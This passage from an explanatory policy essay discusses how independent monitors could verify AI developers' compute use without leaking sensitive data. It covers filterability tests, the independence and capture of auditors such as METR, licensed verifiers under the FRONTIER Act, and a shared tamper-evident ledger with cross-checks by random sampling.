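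Better analysis might not help, because software that detects a forbidden run could also combine compute totals with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers to infer a company's plans. War on the Rocks adds that a country has to consider what today's AI systems can learn from the records and what future ones might.

This is a serious argument against giving a rival government detailed compute records, but it doesn't hold in every case. Comparing chip serial numbers can improve an inventory while revealing little that the chip maker didn't already know. A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had stayed within a compute limit without revealing how much it had used. The argument is also weaker for companies in the same country, particularly those that already rent from the same cloud operators.

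War on the Rocks proposes a "filterability" test, under which the monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from other information, and the inspected party should be able to verify what the monitor collected, kept and disclosed. A pool could meet part of this test by giving each developer a list of every record the monitor opened and every figure that left the system. It is unknown whether a pool could meet the whole test against a determined government.

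### One monitor or several

A single pooled monitor would be easier to coordinate, but everyone would depend on its competence and independence. The field already relies heavily on METR, which assessed four companies in its pilot, has employees inside Anthropic and has agreed to work inside OpenAI. 李 reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, was also on a list of possible scientific advisers for the planned standards body, though the planners had not yet approached everyone on the list. If one organisation both advised on the standards and carried out the audits, outsiders would have less reason to expect it to notice its own mistakes.

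This concentration has practical reasons. The nonprofit Fathom told NPR that only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs experts to match every role in the development team. For a compute monitor, that would include people who understand job scheduling and cloud billing as well as AI training. Hiring several complete teams would be difficult at first.

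Embedding auditors at a company can also make them less independent. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law, told Krywko that working alongside employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Koivula and Tlaie recommend moving assessors to a different company after a fixed period. In a pool, rotation would also let inspectors compare how different developers keep their records, although developers would worry more about leaks.

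Fathom (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act's approach, in which several licensed verifiers would compete and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed in practice. Competition could encourage better methods, but a developer that chose its own verifier might pick the most lenient. The threat of losing a licence offers some protection against this, but lawsuits would add little because the bill would shield verifiers from most claims over catastrophic harm, except those for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. An assessment fund that assigned verifiers to developers would address the incentive for leniency more directly.

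Several monitors could still compare records across companies if they used one shared ledger. It would list each chip's serial number and owner, the GPU-hours that operators billed and those that developers logged, and hashes of the detailed logs. All the monitors could see the entries, but only the one assigned to a developer could open that developer's logs. Anyone correcting an entry would have to leave the original visible, so neither a developer nor a monitor could change the records unnoticed.

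The monitors could also check each other's work. Suppose a monitor had wrongly accepted 20 false entries, either through carelessness or because the developer had influenced it. If a second monitor rechecked a random 10 percent of all entries and could recognise the false ones, it would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.9^20 = 88 percent

This would require the second monitor to see some of the underlying logs, which slightly increases the risk of a leak. It would also fail if both monitors relied on the same false ledger entry, such as an operator's chip count, so they would still need some evidence from outside the ledger.

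A regulator would be well placed to run the ledger, because it could require companies to submit entries and fine them for false ones. Independent monitors could examine the entries and publish their disagreements with each other or with the regulator, within agreed limits on confidential information. Until a law gives a regulator these powers, a nonprofit could run a smaller version for companies that volunteer, starting with totals from two developers and a cloud operator they both use.
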